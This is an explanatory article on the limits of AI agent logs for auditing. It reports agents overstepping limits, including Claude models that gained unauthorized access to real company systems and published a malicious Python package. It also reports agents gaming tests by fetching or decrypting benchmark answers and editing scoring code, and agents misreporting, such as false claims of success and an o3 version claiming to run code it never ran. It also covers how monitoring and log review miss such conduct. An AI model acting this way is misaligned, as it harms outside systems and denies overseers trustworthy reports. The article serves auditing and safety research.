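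3. PowerShell removes the single quotes, which only mark where the message starts and ends, and keeps `Fix "dose" field`.
4. PowerShell has to give Git everything as one line of text. The message contains spaces, so PowerShell puts double quotes around it, but it doesn't mark the inner quotes as part of the message. The line now ends with `"Fix "dose" field"`.
5. Git splits the line into its parts, treats every double quote as a boundary, and receives `Fix dose field`.

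Git saves the change under the wrong message and reports success. The log accurately records both the original command and the report of success. Tamper-evident logging wouldn't reveal the problem, because nobody altered the log. Two missing quotation marks do little harm here, but the same fault can make a program search for the wrong text or open the wrong file.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a command through its Bash tool on Windows, the wrapper merges double backslashes into single ones and cuts off commands longer than about 8,000 characters.

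Rerunning old commands would be unsafe because some of them change files. Yang, Li and colleagues instead sent each recorded command along its original path to a stand-in program that only reported what it received. They then used the receiving program's rules to check whether any difference mattered, since different texts can mean the same thing.

### How often commands change

The main data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made in 261 work sessions. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0 percent of the 7,491 calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. The PowerShell routes changed 6.6 percent of the calls at risk there. Together they changed 1,199 calls, or about 2.5 percent of the total. When the wrapper merged backslashes, 80.7 percent of the commands did the wrong thing without an error message.

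These sessions all come from six developers at one company, working on Windows over 11 weeks, so their rates may not be typical. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 calls at risk changed.

On Linux, a harness doesn't change a command if it passes the whole command to its shell as one argument. Yang, Li and colleagues found no changes in 1,779 calls from four harnesses, 4,012 calls from nine developers and 161,214 further Codex calls. But three Linux harnesses, OpenHands, SWE-ReX and Terminus-2, process commands first and change some of them. Terminus-2 types commands into an interactive window, where a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can call up an earlier command. This changed 186 of 245 batches of keystrokes that contained a tab or such an exclamation mark. The fault therefore depends on how each harness starts its commands, and developers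 can test for it.

### Failures blamed on the wrong part

A changed command often fails with an error message about its text, so the failure looks like the model's mistake. In the Windows sessions, 426 calls failed because Bash or Python could not parse them. The researchers traced 306 of these failures to the path, so in those cases the model had written a valid command.

They also tested whether a reader could work this out from the log. Two people labelled a sample of failed commands and agreed on the cause of 102. The path had caused 56 of these. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, was then given the logs. Given each log all at once, it attributed 97 of the 102 failures (95.1 percent) to the agent's model and none to the path. Given each log step by step, it correctly attributed 29 of the 56 failures to the path, but also wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 to it.

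A current model would probably do better. The sample also deliberately included each kind of failure, so the path's share of it is little evidence of its share in ordinary use. But any reader would still have some difficulty, because the log doesn't contain what the program received. To know what a command did, an auditor would need a second record, made where the command arrives.

The best evidence that the path caused these failures is a repair experiment, in which the researchers replayed failed test tasks with the model's actions unchanged and only the faulty step repaired. Of the 173 tasks in which a command had changed, 137 succeeded on replay, compared with none of the 187 without a changed command.

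### What a model saw and discounted

Logs are a better record of what came back to the model, since the harness can store the same text it adds to the model's input. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) used such logs extensively. It examined incidents in which four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

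The company first reported three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said that the models appeared to have mistaken the internet for part of a simulation, because they regularly called it a simulation in their chains of thought. The later assessment withdraws that explanation and concedes that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

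The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose transcript contains 1,881 actions. Investigators could see that the model reached the real internet at action 30 and, between actions 60 and 69, decided to publish a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Outside machines installed the package around action 1,400.

To check how the model had treated its evidence, the investigators showed each tool result, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real. In the original transcript, the model's reasoning clearly labelled only three results as real, about 1 percent. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and left the question open for the rest. Some of the gap may arise because the copies were asked directly and the original wasn't. That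 can't explain the 72 percent, because the original reasoning did take a position on those results, usually the opposite of the copies' judgment.

The investigators also edited the transcript shortly before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of runs, about as often as before. It abandoned that route every time only when they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. So at this point in the transcript, the doubts the model wrote down had little effect on what it did next, and someone couldn't have known that from reading the transcript alone.

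A single transcript can also make a rare outcome look typical. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack. When investigators restarted the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. It never stopped when they replaced the name with that of a fictitious company, so the real name did influence the decision, though chance also played a large part.

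A Claude model made up the tool results in the longer reruns, and other models graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models. It has given the evaluation group METR access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

### Agents that looked up the test answers

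Logs have been especially useful for finding agents that fetch the answers to a test. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether an agent fetched an answer or researched it, but the log records the request for the page containing the answer.

In 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that runs many agents on shared benchmarks, reported eight cases in which an agent had found the correct answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, or in an online paper. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents searching for published solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It also found that some agents had read a solution in a configuration file that the testers had left accessible.

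BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Its makers had published the answers in encrypted form. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking, found the password in public code and decrypted the whole set, according to The Decoder.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for such behaviour systematically in the logs of five open agents on BrowseComp. It searched for requests aimed at benchmark sites, then had a model check whether the returned text matched the question, and counted a run only if both signs were present. It also measured accuracy after blocking the sites and restricting access to local files.

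| Agent | Flagged runs | Accuracy in flagged runs | The same, after blocking | Overall accuracy | The same, after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

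Fetched answers raised the scores, but by less than one percentage point overall for three of the five agents. Pang and colleagues have some stake in the result because they built a competing agent, for which they report no flagged runs, but anyone with the logs could check the result.

The third and fourth columns also show that fetching a page is weak evidence that a particular answer came from it. With the sites blocked, the agents still solved between 46 and 76 percent of the flagged questions, so they often didn't need the leaked answer. In one run, an agent recognised that its question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and received a record that gave the years 1988 to 1996. It answered with those years, but it had already found them in independent sources earlier in the log, so the log shows that it had access to the record but not whether it relied on it. In another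 run, the agent opened a benchmark's data and wrote that the entry "directly gives the answer", so that log at least contains the agent's own statement that it used what it found.

Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved search of the logs from a multi-agent run flagged 11 questions as solved in an unintended way. With the leaks removed, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that 5 of 11 were still correct.

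### When the log contradicts the agent

An agent's final message often describes what it did, and an auditor can check that description against a log. In 2025, the research lab Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often generated claims that it had run code, although it had no tool for doing so. An auditor with a log can easily settle such a case, because any tool call the agent made should have a matching entry.

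Other mismatches take more reading to find. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases that evaluators had found in logs. Some agents were asked to reproduce a study's figures by running its scripts, but copied the figures from a text file instead. Others returned a solution written to fit the expected output, or edited the scoring code so that it reported success. In each case the submitted work looked genuine, and the problem was visible only in the steps that led to it.

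In tests by Yang, Li and colleagues, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs, about 70 percent, as completed. That rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because the agents were mostly older open models and the researchers chose tasks that were likely to trigger a changed command.

The cause of a false report also affects whether an auditor can detect it from the log. In one set of tasks, 13 models each had to save a change with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with a false claim of success. When Git had reported success, the agent's account matched its log, so an auditor could have found the error only by inspecting the saved message. In other tasks, one model never ran its program but reported that it had finished, and the log was enough to show that the report was false.

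Asking a model about its actions afterwards can't replace the log, because its answers can depend on how the question is worded. When Anthropic's investigators paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked whether its actions could cause real harm, the model acknowledged that they could in 13 percent of its answers. When the investigators described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share was 27 percent, although the model's actions up to that point were the same.

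### The work of reading

These logs contain far more text than people can read. After its first report, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged transcripts would take one person about 380 years of full-time work. Claude reviewed them instead and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity.

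Such a review can miss relevant transcripts. In the earlier search, an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed were the relevant ones, but the search missed a set from other runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic's first check of the BrowseComp logs also missed 3 answers fetched by a single Opus 4.6 agent and 9 fetched by a Sonnet 4.6 agent, which an improved version of the check then found.

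Outside investigators face the same problem. METR (2026) examined an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. There were over a thousand extremely long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Its data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in one laboratory's monitoring of its internal agents.

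CAISI tries to make model readers more reliable by giving each transcript to several models, together with the intended solution. Each model scores the transcript for signs of cheating, gives its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists, by number, the messages that support its view. CAISI averages the results and reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. The message numbers let a person find the evidence without reading the whole transcript.

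Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the models' labels with people's labels on logs that nobody used when writing the models' instructions. They tried a version of this on a benchmark of airline customer service agents. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for answers that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures, and the researchers checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

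The faults are real, but the size of the increase should be treated with some caution. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, and removing such tasks would raise the average even if they were difficult but not faulty. The same study found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules about four times as often.

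Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a log for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task, so even a model that performs poorly as an agent can read logs competently. This seems right for visible events such as a forbidden refund, but less so for the 102 failed commands, where the model used 20,000 to 43,000 tokens per failure and agreed with the human labels barely more than expected by chance. The human labels in that study were also fallible, and the label the annotators had agreed on was overturned for 13 items after the commands were run.

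### Influences that leave no entry

All these counts depend on what the researchers chose to look for. Pang and colleagues searched for known benchmark sites and names, so they could have missed an answer copied to a page with an ordinary address. In its large scan, Anthropic looked for signs of internet access, so the results give little evidence about misconduct that doesn't require it. In both cases the true number could be higher than the reported one, and the logs don't show how much higher.

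An agent's log contains no searchable sign that the agent used knowledge from its model's weights. Pang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the BrowseComp questions without access to the web or to any files, and it answered up to 28 percent of them correctly. Open models built on one version of Qwen averaged 1.5 percent. The researchers point out that a strong model with a search tool might guess the answer first and then search only to confirm it, and its log could look just like a log of genuine research. The flagged runs in their table don't include such cases, and nobody can estimate from the logs how many there were.
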